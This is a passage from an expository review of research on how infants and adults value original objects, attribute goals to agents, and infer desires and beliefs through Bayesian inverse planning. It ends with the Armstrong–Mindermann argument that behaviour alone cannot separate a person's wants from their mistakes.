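The results for the bone and the rock make it unlikely that Indian respondents misunderstood the machine or that the value of a dollar explains the gap. A weaker belief in contagion is also unlikely to explain it, since Gjersoe and colleagues cite studies in which Indian children and adults were, if anything, more concerned about contamination than Americans. They favor individualism as the explanation, because they think it leads Americans to place a higher value on objects connected with unique people. Comparing two countries cannot establish this, since the United States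 and India differ in many other ways.

The first study also averaged personal desire with market price, and the second measured only price, so respondents may partly have been reporting what they thought other people would pay. The safest conclusion is that adults in both countries value at least some originals above perfect copies, and that the value added by a connection to a person differs between the countries.

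### Which boat is the original?

In the ancient puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, unlike the earlier cases, it is unclear which object is the original. Rose, Machery and colleagues, in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, told people about John, who built a rowboat called Drifter thirty years ago and has since replaced every plank. He kept the old planks, and last month he assembled them into a second boat from the original plans. Two friends disagree about which boat is Drifter.

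The researchers asked people the question in 22 countries and 18 languages. Of the 2,426 who understood the story, 64 per cent chose the repaired boat. In Italy 82 per cent did, while in Mongolia opinion was evenly split. Among the Nasa, an indigenous people in Colombia, 71 per cent chose the boat made of the old planks. So did 63 per cent of the 38 Bedouin respondents in Israel, but with so few people the result could be chance. People on both sides were confident, at about 79 out of 100.

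The repaired boat fits the infant's criteria better, because it has been one connected body throughout, whereas the original planks spent years as separate pieces in a shed. More than a third of respondents still chose the old planks, so many adults evidently also use sameness of material to decide which object is which. Rose and colleagues conclude that the concept of persistence contains both criteria, and that people weigh them differently.

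*How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020) objects that these results have no bearing on whether the story is a genuine puzzle, because people can disagree with one another without any of them feeling torn. But when later studies let British and American adults answer that both boats are Drifter, this was the most common answer. When they had to choose one, about two thirds picked the repaired boat if a friend wanted to borrow Drifter for an outing, but only half did if Drifter was going to a museum.

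In these studies, people judged which boat is Drifter, not which one they would want to keep. Still, the results suggest that "the original" does not always refer to a single object. Someone who treasures Drifter may never have had to decide whether she treasures the planks or the boat that John kept repairing, and her attachment may not determine the answer.

### From infants' tracking to adults' attachments

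Infants track individual objects from about four months, and a few years later children turn down copies of the things they sleep with. The idea that the later attachment grows out of the earlier tracking is an inference, not something these experiments have shown.

There is some support for this idea. A person can be attached to one object and not its exact copy only if they can represent it as that particular object, and the infant's system is an early way of doing this. Adults still rely on where an object is and how it moves in rapid perception. Xu and Carey describe flickering displays in which adults see a red square turn into a green circle if that requires less movement than two shapes each keeping their own colour and form.

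But the infant experiments mostly test how many objects an infant expects over a minute or so. Moore and Meltzoff (2009), in *Numerical Identity and the Development of Object Permanence*, distinguish this from recognizing an object as the same one encountered before. Infants' memory for individual objects is also fragile. When Kaldy and Leslie (2005) hid two objects one after the other, 6.5-month-olds remembered only the shape of the second. And adults often have not tracked the object at all. Someone who buys Kennedy's sweater at auction, for example, relies on documents and other people's word.

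A test of this inference could give toddlers a choice between their own blanket and a duplicate that they cannot tell apart by sight, touch or smell. In one condition, the child would watch both blankets all the way to their hiding places. In the other, an experimenter would shuffle the blankets out of the child's sight. If attachment draws on tracking, children should go to their own blanket in the first condition and choose at random in the second. If they are equally happy with either blanket even when they have followed both, tracking alone is not enough to make them care which one they get.

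Researchers could also follow children from infancy and test whether those who are better at re-identifying objects at 12 months are more likely to refuse a copy at 4 years, controlling for general memory and language. Including communities where children rarely have a blanket or toy of their own would help show how much of the preference for the original comes from owning things.

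## Agents and goals in infancy

Infants seem to assume that some things move by themselves and act efficiently towards a goal. Psychologists call these things agents. A cyclist is an agent, but her bicycle isn't, because it stays in the shed until something moves it. When she walks to the shed to go for a ride, an onlooker can see her legs and the direction she is walking in, but not her goal. The goal is a latent variable, so anyone who wants to help her or get in her way has to infer it.

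Infants can treat a nonhuman object as an agent. Luo and Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 5-month-olds attributed a goal to a box that moved by itself. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues, 2019) mentions two cues besides self-movement that researchers have proposed: an agent may reach the same end in different ways, or produce an effect when it reaches that end.

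### The teleological stance

In *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (2003), György Gergely and Gergely Csibra gave an influential account of how infants understand agents. They propose that infants take a "teleological stance", explaining an action by the end it serves. An infant relates the action to the situation, including any obstacles, and to the goal, which is the state of affairs the action brings about. She assumes that the agent will take the most efficient action the situation allows, so she can work out any one of the three from the other two.

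Suppose a ball with eyes has the goal of reaching a cone on the other side of a wall. An infant who sees the wall and knows the goal can predict that the ball will jump. If a screen hides the ground in front of the cone and the ball jumps, she can infer that there is an obstacle behind it. If the film stops while the ball is in mid-air, she can infer where it is heading. Csibra, Gergely and two colleagues reported in 2003 that one-year-olds can infer both a hidden obstacle and the outcome of an unfinished action.

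None of this requires an idea of the agent's mind. The infant uses the wall itself to predict the jump, whether or not the agent has noticed the wall, and treats the goal as a future state of the world rather than a wish in the agent's head. The stance gives wrong predictions when an agent is mistaken about the situation, because predicting those actions requires some idea of belief.

The classic experiment is *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995). Twelve-month-olds watched an agent leap over an obstacle to reach its goal until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the obstacle and showed the agent either making the same leap or going straight to the goal. Infants looked longer at the now needless leap, even though it was the movement they had been watching. A control group had first seen the same leaps with the obstacle standing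 beyond the goal, where it blocked nothing. These infants did not look longer at the leap in the test, so a preference for the familiar, which could explain the drawbridge result, is unlikely to explain this one.

*Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) points out that infants could pass this test without any notion of cost. They might assume only that agents go in straight lines when nothing is in the way. Or they might have noticed during the experiment that this agent was efficient, or that it always jumped just high enough to clear the barrier.

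To test these possibilities, Liu and Spelke showed 20 six-month-olds a smiling red ball that jumped over tall barriers to reach a blue cone. Then a much lower barrier fell in its path, and the ball made either a low jump or a high one they had seen before. The infants looked at the high jump for 16.2 seconds and at the low one for 11.4. Both paths were curved, so the infants could not have told them apart using a rule about straight lines. When the barriers fell beyond the cone, another 20 infants looked about equally long at the two jumps (11.2 and 12.8 seconds), so the first group had not just preferred higher or faster movement.

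A third group first watched the ball jump for no reason and then saw a barrier block its way for the first time. These infants also looked longer at the high jump (12.5 seconds against 10.2). They could not have been generalising from efficient behaviour, because they had not seen any.

With nothing in the way, a low jump still takes less effort than a high one, but infants in the second group did not expect the low jump. Liu and Spelke suggest that infants who see an agent acting wastefully stop expecting efficiency from it, but only until its situation changes. This is reasonable, since earlier studies also found that infants suspend their expectations in this way. It is less clear what infants take "cost" to be. They may only be comparing path lengths, without any idea of physical effort or the difficulty of planning.

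### Reaching for a thing or for a place

The ball had only one possible goal, but people usually have several things within reach. In *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach* (1998), Amanda Woodward showed 6- and 9-month-olds a person who repeatedly reached for one of two toys. After the toys switched places, the person sometimes reached for the same toy in its new place and sometimes for the other toy, which was now in the old place. Infants looked longer when she reached for the other toy, even though her arm moved exactly as before. They had apparently taken the first toy to be her goal. In a later study, Woodward found that 5- and 9-month-olds did not attribute such a goal when the person merely dropped the back of her hand onto the toy.

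Three-month-olds, who cannot yet reach for and grasp things, look equally long at both events in Woodward's test. But they pass it after a few minutes of wearing Velcro-covered "sticky mittens", which let them pick up toys by batting at them. Many psychologists took this to mean that infants learn what reaching is for by doing it themselves.

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, Liu and Spelke, 2023) offered another explanation. A person who always reaches for the same bear in the same place might want the bear, or might want to touch that place. Older infants favour the bear because they have learned that people usually reach for objects. Three-month-olds may already understand that the person has a goal, but not yet favour either possibility. If so, they should be able to work out the goal from better evidence.

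In each experiment, the objects changed colour and a bell rang when the actor touched one. The table gives infants' average looking time in seconds when the actor then reached for a new object and when the actor reached to a new place.

| What infants saw first | New object | New place |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches for one object in one place | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| Reaches for one object in two places | 13.2 | 9.5 |
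| Reaches for two objects in one place | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| Reaches for two objects in one place, with the actor sitting elsewhere at test | 9.3 | 15.0 |
| A hand falling on one object in two places | 11.4 | 11.6 |

The first experiment tested 20 infants in a laboratory. The others tested 24 each over video calls, where infants looked for less time overall, so looking times can be compared fairly only within each row. Infants in the second row expected the actor to keep reaching for the same object, and those in the third expected the actor to keep reaching to the same place. The fourth row rules out the possibility that infants had only memorised the arm's path, because both test reaches followed new paths.

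The last row suggests that infants were not just noticing which object lit up. But the actor in that experiment also looked away and touched the object with the back of his hand. Woo and colleagues changed all of these at once, so they cannot say which change affects whether a movement looks purposeful to a three-month-old.

If infants understand this much before they can reach, the mittens may help by showing them that touching a thing does something to it, rather than by giving them practice at moving their arms. An experiment that Liu, Brooks and Spelke published in 2019 points to this explanation. Three-month-olds watched a person reach over a barrier to a ball, and then saw the barrier removed. They expected the person to reach straight for the ball only if it had lit up at the person's touch, and not if the hand had stopped short and the ball had lit up by itself.

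Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, reviewed two decades of work with infants too young to reach and pooled the data in a "mega-analysis". They describe two seemingly contradictory findings. Training with mittens leads infants to expect efficient reaches towards particular objects, but under some conditions infants have these expectations without training. The second finding is hard to reconcile with the view that infants must act before they can understand action. However, while three-month-olds show a grasp of goals when experimenters make the effects of an action obvious or vary the right things, they don't show it in Woodward's original test.

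### How much a goal is worth

People infer how strongly someone wants a thing as well as which thing they want. If a hiker climbs a steep wall to reach one lake and turns back from the same wall on the way to another, then

value of the first lake > cost of the climb > value of the second lake.

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which infants watched an agent approach two goals equally often, but take a costly action for one and refuse to do so for the other. When the agent could then choose freely, infants expected it to choose the goal it had worked harder for. This goes beyond the teleological stance, because the infant has to compare how much the two goals are worth to the agent. Psychologists call the assumption that agents weigh rewards against costs the "naive utility calculus", and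 models of inverse planning give it a mathematical form.

Infants should then also be able to predict an agent's choice from what the options are worth to it. *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* (Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three experiments, each with 24 ten-month-olds. In the first, an agent repeatedly chose one kind of fruit over another, such as a banana over a strawberry, and then chose between one banana and three. If infants expect agents to prefer more of a good thing, they should look longer when the agent takes one. They instead looked longer when it took three (19.3 seconds against 15.0), though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

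In the other two experiments, the agent chose between identical bananas behind a high wall and a low one. In one, infants looked slightly longer when the agent jumped the high wall than when it jumped the low one (29.9 seconds against 27.1), but only 14 of the 24 did so. When Schlingloff and colleagues repeated the experiment without sound effects, infants looked longer when the agent jumped the low wall (25.5 seconds against 21.0). Neither difference was statistically significant.

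Infants may have inferred that the banana behind the high wall was better. That would be consistent with the 2017 result, but it makes the theory hard to test, because infants could explain almost any choice this way. Schlingloff and colleagues also suggest that ten-month-olds may not compare options at all. Infants in Woodward's experiment may have ignored the ball and just noted that the person was after the bear. But if the bear is the only toy present at first, infants have no expectation about which toy the person will reach for when a second one appears, so the toy that the person passed over evidently makes a difference.

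A follow-up with older infants was a little more encouraging. *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal that can be reached* (Schlingloff-Nemecz, Csibra and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eyes of 48 infants aged 14 to 16 months while an agent set off towards two identical balls, one near and one far, each behind an open doorway. The film froze before it was clear which ball the agent would go to. Of the time infants spent looking at the two balls, 61 per cent went to the nearer one, which is clearly more than half. When there were no balls, infants looked at the nearer doorway 54 per cent of the time, which is not clearly above half. But a direct comparison of the two conditions, also planned in advance, found no evidence of a difference. Infants may also have been looking for any ball near the agent without thinking about effort. An experiment in which the nearest ball is the hardest to reach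 would separate these explanations.

### Anticipating goals or paths

Most of these experiments measure how infants react after an agent has acted. If infants attribute goals, they might also look to the goal before the agent reaches it. Cannon and Woodward reported in 2012 that 11-month-olds do. Infants watched a hand grasp the same one of two toys several times. The toys then swapped places, and the hand started to move but stopped. Infants looked towards the toy it had been grasping, in its new place. But in an experiment with an animated fish, published the same year by Daum and colleagues, 9- and 12-month-olds looked towards the fish's old path. Only three-year-olds and adults anticipated the goal.

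To find out why the results differed, Ganglmayer and colleagues ran five experiments with 144 infants, changing the fish experiment step by step until it matched Cannon and Woodward's as closely as possible. They filmed new videos because the originals were not available. A second laboratory tested 104 infants, toddlers and adults on both a human hand and an animated agent. Infants did not anticipate the goal in any of the experiments. They looked to where the agent had moved before, whether it was a fish or a hand. One of the researchers, Paulus, argues against the looking-time method, but the result held in two laboratories and the infants' eye movements followed a clear pattern, so it is more than one critic's failure to find an effect.

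Infants may recognise that a reach doesn't fit a person's goal but be unable to use the goal to predict the reach in the second or so before the hand arrives. Similarly, toddlers search for a ball under a shelf even though the shelf must have stopped it.

Woo's experiments suggest another possibility, that Ganglmayer's infants took the place to be the goal. Before the toys changed places, the hand or fish had always gone to the same object in the same place, so infants who made this assumption would look where Ganglmayer's infants did. This would not explain why infants of the same age favour the object in Woodward's test. Researchers could check it by repeating the eye-tracking experiment with an object that appears in several places beforehand, as in the second row of the table. If infants still look along an old path, they are probably not using the goal to predict the movement.

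### Helpers and hinderers

Infants may care whether someone achieves a goal, as well as recognize what the goal is. The best-known evidence comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. They showed 6- and 10-month-olds a puppet show in which a wooden shape with eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. Sometimes a helper pushed the climber to the top from below, and at other times a hinderer pushed it down from above. An experimenter then offered the infant a choice between the helper and the hinderer. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper.

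A preference for helpers depends on a latent variable, the goal of the one being helped. When one shape pushes another up a slope, the push is help only if the climber wants to get to the top. Experimenters can check whether infants just like upward pushing by replacing the climber with an inanimate object and keeping the pushing the same. If infants choose the upward pusher only when there is a climber, their choice depends on the climber's goal, or at least on its being an agent.

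Later attempts to repeat the finding had mixed results, so 37 laboratories on five continents ran the experiment together under a preregistered plan. The project, ManyBabies 4, covered a far wider range of places than the other studies in this section. It tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of 567 of them. Of the infants who saw the climber, 49.34 per cent chose the helper. Of those who saw an inanimate object, 55.85 per cent chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other.

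Lucca and colleagues tested hundreds of infants, so they would very likely have detected a preference close to the size of the one reported in 2007 if it existed. They conclude that the effect is weaker than earlier studies estimated, develops later, or doesn't exist.

The paper also reported that infants who had habituated to the puppet show were more likely to choose the helper or the upward pusher than infants who had not (53.29 per cent against 49.21), but Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) withdrew this claim in their *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"*. A defender of the original finding could have used the claim to argue that infants prefer helpers once they have taken in the events properly. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues had coded the inanimate-object condition as zero in the statistical model, so the estimated effect of habituation, 0.70, applied only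 to infants in that condition. Across both conditions the estimate is 0.20, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.25 to 0.63, which is compatible with no effect. The correction does not change the main result.

The null result is evidence about what infants prefer, but much weaker evidence about what they understand. Infants might choose at random because they see only shapes sliding on a slope, or because they know the climber is trying to reach the top but don't mind who pushes it. Their choices can't show which explanation is right. The experiments with barriers and reaching hands don't depend on infants liking anyone, so the replication doesn't affect them. Woo and colleagues cited the hill studies as evidence that infants understand the goals of actions they cannot yet perform, and they now have to rely on the other studies they cite, such as those with jumps over barriers.

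The result counts more heavily against the idea that people are born liking those who help others. Spelke already thought that moral evaluation is probably learned, and the replication fits her view. But ManyBabies 4 tested only one scenario, with one measure, in infants under eleven months old. It does not show whether infants prefer helpers in other situations, such as when one character helps another open a box, or when children begin to care whether other people achieve their goals.

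## Inferring goals and beliefs by inverse planning

Infants can only show which of two events holds their attention longer, but adults can say how likely each possible goal is, so psychologists can compare their answers with numerical predictions. Many of these predictions come from models of inverse planning, which means inferring an agent's goals or beliefs by asking which of them would make its actions sensible. This reverses planning, which starts with a goal and works out what to do.

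### The calculation

The observer first needs a model of how agents plan. For each goal an agent might have, every available action has an expected value, which in the simplest case is just minus the cost of reaching the goal that way. Agents usually choose the best action, but not always:

P(action | goal, environment) ∝ exp(β × expected value)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. An agent with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very high β almost always chooses the best action. The observer then uses Bayes's rule to run the model backwards:

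P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, which is how likely the observer thought the goal was before the agent did anything.

Suppose a man leaving a station is going either to the bakery (goal A) or to the library (goal B), and an onlooker thinks the two are equally likely. Route 1 costs him 6 units of effort if he is going to the bakery and 8 if he is going to the library. Route 2 costs 8 for the bakery and 6 for the library. He takes route 2. If β is 1, a man going to the library would do this with probability

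e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88

and a man going to the bakery would do it with probability 0.12. The onlooker should therefore be 88 per cent confident that he is going to the library. If β is only 0.2, the man's choices are so erratic that the same observation justifies just 60 per cent.

The prior matters too. If the onlooker had initially given the library only a one in ten chance, seeing route 2 would raise this to 45 per cent at β = 1, so the bakery would still be the better guess. More observations help. If the man has the same goal on three days and takes route 2 each time, an onlooker who started with equal priors should be over 99 per cent confident in the library at β = 1, and 77 per cent confident at β = 0.2.

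Like the teleological stance, this calculation can be done without considering what the agent believes. It adds degrees of confidence and allows for agents who are only roughly efficient.

### Guessing where an alien is going

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared the calculation with people's judgements. Sixteen people watched 99 short films of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, marked A, B and C. The researchers told them that the dots were intelligent aliens who could not pass through walls. Each film stopped before the alien reached its goal, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

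The researchers tried three assumptions about goals. In model M1, the alien has one fixed goal, so any detour must be a mistake. In M2, the goal can change along the way. In M3, the alien can have a subgoal, like someone who stops to post a letter on the way home. They compared these models with a simple heuristic, that the alien is probably going to whichever goal it last moved towards.

In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths taken by one alien and predicted how it would travel from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

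| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal (M2) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal (M3) | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the heuristic did almost as well as the best inverse-planning model (0.96 against 0.97), because an alien's last step usually points to its goal, so the two made similar predictions for most of the films. The films with a gap in the wall were more informative. When an alien walked around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought goal A was nearly twice as likely as goal B, even though the alien's latest steps fitted both equally well. An alien going to B would have taken the shortcut. The heuristic ignores everything before the last step, so it rated A and B about equally.

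No single model did best in all three experiments. This could make the theory look too flexible, because researchers who can choose the kind of goal after seeing people's answers are more likely to find a good fit. Baker and colleagues partly answered this by calculating how well each model explained the aliens' movements, without using people's judgements. In every experiment, the model that best explained the movements also best matched participants' judgements. People may therefore choose the kind of goal that makes most sense of everything they have seen. But all the participants came from MIT's pool of volunteers, and they watched dots in mazes, where efficient movement is easy to recognise.

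### The student and the food trucks

The models assumed that the aliens knew the whole maze, but people often act on incomplete or mistaken beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to cover such beliefs. In its main example, a hungry student leaves his office. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

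People conclude that he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. The Mexican truck isn't there, so nobody could infer his goal from the object he was approaching. If he had liked Korean food best, he would have stopped at the first truck, and if he had preferred Lebanese food to Korean, he would have stayed at the second. His walk makes sense only if he wanted a third option and thought he might find it.

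The model infers his beliefs and desires together. Let S be the situation, V what the student sees, B₀ his belief at the start, B₁ his belief after looking, D his desires and A his action. For a single step,

P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S | A) ∝ P(A | B₁, D) × P(B₁ | V, B₀) × P(V | S) × P(B₀, D, S)

The first factor on the right is the planning equation again, except that the student now plans using what he believes. The second describes how he updates his belief when he sees something. The third describes what he can see from where he stands. The last is the observer's prior. The full model repeats this for every step he takes.

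Sixteen people judged the student's beliefs and desires in 73 scenarios. In another experiment, 176 people could not see three food carts and had to infer the carts' locations from the path of someone searching for their favourite cart. The researchers compared the full model with two weakened versions, one in which the agent always knows the truth and one in which walking takes no effort. They also tested a heuristic that links movements directly to judgements.

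| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Both weakened models failed completely at inferring beliefs. This is unsurprising for the one that does not allow false beliefs, but the other's failure shows that effort matters too. If walking takes no effort, a trip around the building is weak evidence of what the student expected to find there.

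The motion heuristic matched people's judgements of belief as well as the full model did (0.77 against 0.78), although it did worse on desires. Its ten weights were fitted to the participants' own ratings, and its predictions mostly fell into two clusters, so it missed finer differences. Even so, the judgements of belief in this experiment are poor evidence that people reason about minds instead of relying on cues from movement. The experiment with hidden carts is better evidence, because the heuristic reached only 0.61 there, even with 48 newly fitted weights.

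The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. People's judgements of desire differed mainly between types, so the correlation of 0.91 for desires mainly reflects those differences. Within a type, the model's predictions had no clear relationship to people's judgements. The model therefore explains what people infer from different kinds of trip, but there is little sign that small differences in distance affect their judgements of desire in the way it predicts. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which no rational agent would have acted as the student did.

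### Rewards, costs and more complicated desires

In the naive utility calculus, agents try to maximise

utility = reward − cost.

If a woman takes an apple beside her and leaves a banana across the room, an observer learns only that

reward of apple − cost of reaching it > reward of banana − cost of reaching it.

She may prefer apples, or she may prefer bananas but not enough to cross the room. Crossing the room for the banana would be better evidence of what she likes, just as the hiker's climb to the first lake was better evidence of what the hiker likes.

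Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, argue that both children and adults reason like this, and that it helps them judge who is competent, praiseworthy or friendly. For example, a neighbour who won't hold a door open seems less friendly than one who won't spend a whole day moving furniture, because the first could have helped with almost no effort. Costs can also be latent variables, since an onlooker can't feel how tiring a hill is for someone else. A separate paper, *The naïve utility calculus: Joint inferences about the costs and rewards of actions*, found that a model that infers costs and rewards together fits people's judgements better than simple goal inference does.

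Desires can also have more structure than a single destination. In *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017) built them from simple goals joined by "and", "or" and "then". Suppose someone visits a café and then a bakery, which are equally close to her starting point. She would always go in that order if she wanted the café and then the bakery, but only half the time if she wanted to visit both in any order. Her trip is therefore twice as likely under the ordered desire, and four times as likely if she repeats it the next day. People in the experiment also favoured the ordered desire, and more strongly after seeing the same trip twice.

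Across 19 trials with 33 participants, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings. A simpler model, which favoured the shortest description of a desire that fitted the actions, reached 0.80. But in each trial participants rated only the three desires to which the full model assigned the highest probability, so the experiment does not show whether they would have thought of the same three themselves.

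### Goals that depend on someone else's goals

Someone who wants to help a friend has a goal that depends on the friend's goal. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, expressed this by putting one agent's reward inside another's:

helper's reward = ρ × (other agent's expected reward) − cost of the helper's action

If ρ is positive, the agent wants the other to succeed, which is a simple mathematical version of wanting a friend to be happy. The larger ρ is, the more the agent will give up to help. If ρ is negative, the agent wants the other to fail.

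Twenty adults watched a large agent and a small one in a maze that contained a flower, a tree and sometimes a boulder. At 96 stopping points, they judged the large agent's goal: reaching the flower, reaching the tree, helping or hindering. The inverse-planning model's correlations with their judgements were 0.86 for helping and 0.81 for hindering. A rival model based on ten visual cues, such as the distance between the agents, reached 0.67 and 0.66. The cue model did slightly better for the flower and tree goals. But helping can take forms that look very different, such as moving a boulder, pushing someone forward or stepping aside. When the researchers fitted the cue model to scenes without a boulder and tested it on scenes with one, its correlation fell to 0.42.

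In one film, the small agent was about to reach its goal when the large one pushed it a step closer. People judged this to be help, but the model did not classify it that way, because the small agent hardly needed the push and the large one could have saved its energy. Ullman and colleagues also note that people often help with a goal they think will probably not be reached, which their formula does not explain. People may value taking part in someone's effort as well as the result. The study shows that adults attribute concern for another's goals to moving shapes, but it does not show that the participants had such concern themselves.

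Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) added more realistic physics in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. They made films of two agents that differed in size and strength and could push and carry objects. Their model starts with an estimate of the agents' goals, relationship and strengths, simulates what would happen if the estimate were right, and revises it where the simulation differs from the film. Its correlation with the judgements of 200 people was 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for whether the agents were friendly, neutral or hostile. The correlations were below 0.6 for a version without the physics, a neural network trained on similar films, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose AI model from 2025 that newer ones have since overtaken.

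The model did worst on films in which the agents wanted to take the same object to different places. It identified their goals 59 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people, and often mistook competition for an attempt to stop the other agent. The two are easy to confuse because someone who wants the last chair also has to keep a rival from taking it.

### People who make mistakes

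The maze and food-truck models rely only on β to account for choices that do not suit the agent's goals and beliefs. β makes each choice slightly random, but many human mistakes are not random. Someone who locks himself out of his house may have carried out each step correctly but failed to think ahead.

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) modelled three kinds of mistake. The agent may briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, plan only a few steps ahead, or do something it did not intend. In one puzzle, an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors. It uses its only key, which works once, to open the first door without collecting the other keys it needs. This puts the red gem out of reach, but people still recognised that the agent wanted it as soon as the first door opened. An older model, which assumes that agents plan with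 perfect foresight apart from random slips, shifted towards inferring that the agent wanted a yellow gem that needed no key, so a helper who reasoned this way would bring the wrong gem.

In another task, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. When it stacked "paer", people judged that it was trying to spell "pear". The older model favoured "reap" because it was fewer moves away. Overall, the new model's correlations with people's judgements were 0.87 in the gem puzzles and 0.86 in the spelling task. It did slightly worse than the older model on gem puzzles in which the agent only took a few wrong steps. The older model also did well on short-sighted plans in the spelling task, perhaps because the agent needed only one or two moves to correct them. The new model's extra detail is most useful when a mistake has lasting consequences or changes what the agent seems to want.

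Other actions mislead observers on purpose. Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Leave a trace*, asked 50 people to plan a route to a shared fridge and back for a character who would drop crumbs on the return trip. Another 50 did the same for a character who was stealing a snack and did not want to be caught. The second group took longer routes home. The researchers modelled such a thief as minimising

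w × path length + (1 − w) × probability of being accused,

where w is the weight given to a short walk. To estimate the probability of being accused, the thief has to imagine a detective who is working back from the crumbs.

When another 100 people played the detective, those who knew that the suspects might be deceptive were less sure who was guilty. The model predicted this, and its predictions correlated with the detectives' judgements at 0.97 for honest suspects and 0.93 for deceptive ones. But a simple rule based on each suspect's distance from the fridge and the crumbs reached 0.95 in both cases, and it fitted the judgements about deceptive suspects better than the model did, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. People can clearly plan around what an observer will infer, but it is less clear that they work through the thief's plan when they are the observers.

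### How strong is a desire?

Even a perfect observer cannot learn everything about desires from these equations, because the planning equation always multiplies the expected value by β, and the observer can infer only their product from choices. If the man at the station had costs of 12 and 16 instead of 6 and 8, and a β of 0.5 instead of 1, he would choose each route exactly as often as before.

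An observer can still learn how much a person values one thing relative to another. The student's choices might show that he would walk up to 20 extra steps for Mexican food, which is a ratio of reward to cost. They can't show whether he craves the food and hates walking, or is mildly keen on it and hardly minds the walk. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, regard this ambiguity as harmless because rescaling all of a person's rewards leaves their order unchanged. It matters more when someone has to compare two people. A woman with one spare ticket may want to give it to whichever friend wants it more. To judge this from what they do, she has to assume something about how their scales compare, for instance that an hour in a queue is about as unpleasant for one as for the other.

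Much of what people value also never affects what they do, such as the happiness of a stranger they will never meet. Paul de Font-Reaulx's *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023) proposes inferring such values from other values, using models like the ones above. If someone wants to stay healthy and believes that a medicine works, an observer can predict that she will value the medicine before she needs it. This should work well for things people want as a means to something else, but it is less obvious how it would reveal concern for a distant stranger, which need not serve any other goal.

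### Why behaviour cannot separate wants from mistakes

The problem is deeper if β can be negative, which means that a person tends to choose the worse option. An onlooker who thought that the man at the station had a β of −1 would infer from the same walk a probability of 0.88 that he was going to the bakery. Multiplying both β and all the values by −1 leaves every predicted action unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general result. They suppose that an observer already knows a person's policy, π, which gives the action the person would take in every situation. The person has a reward function R, which describes what they want, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all their biases. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. The proof is to choose a planner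 that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

The man who walks to the library could therefore

- want to reach the library and plan sensibly,
- want to avoid the library and always choose what is worst for him,
- want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or
- want only to make each movement as he makes it, without thinking ahead.

Watching him for longer or in new places would not help, because all four descriptions can predict the same actions everywhere. Acting on the wrong one could also serve him badly. An assistant's regret is how far it falls short of the best it could have done. Whatever the assistant does for him, its regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function consistent with his behaviour.

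Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't choose between these pairs by preferring the simplest, as scientists often do with theories that fit equally well. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. The fixed routine needs little more than the policy, which makes it about as simple as possible. The description in which the man wants to avoid the library only adds two minus signs to the sensible one. The sensible description is probably more complex than the routine, because it has to separate what he wants from the particular ways he falls short.

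This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible description is the shortest. But choosing a language for that reason would assume the answer.

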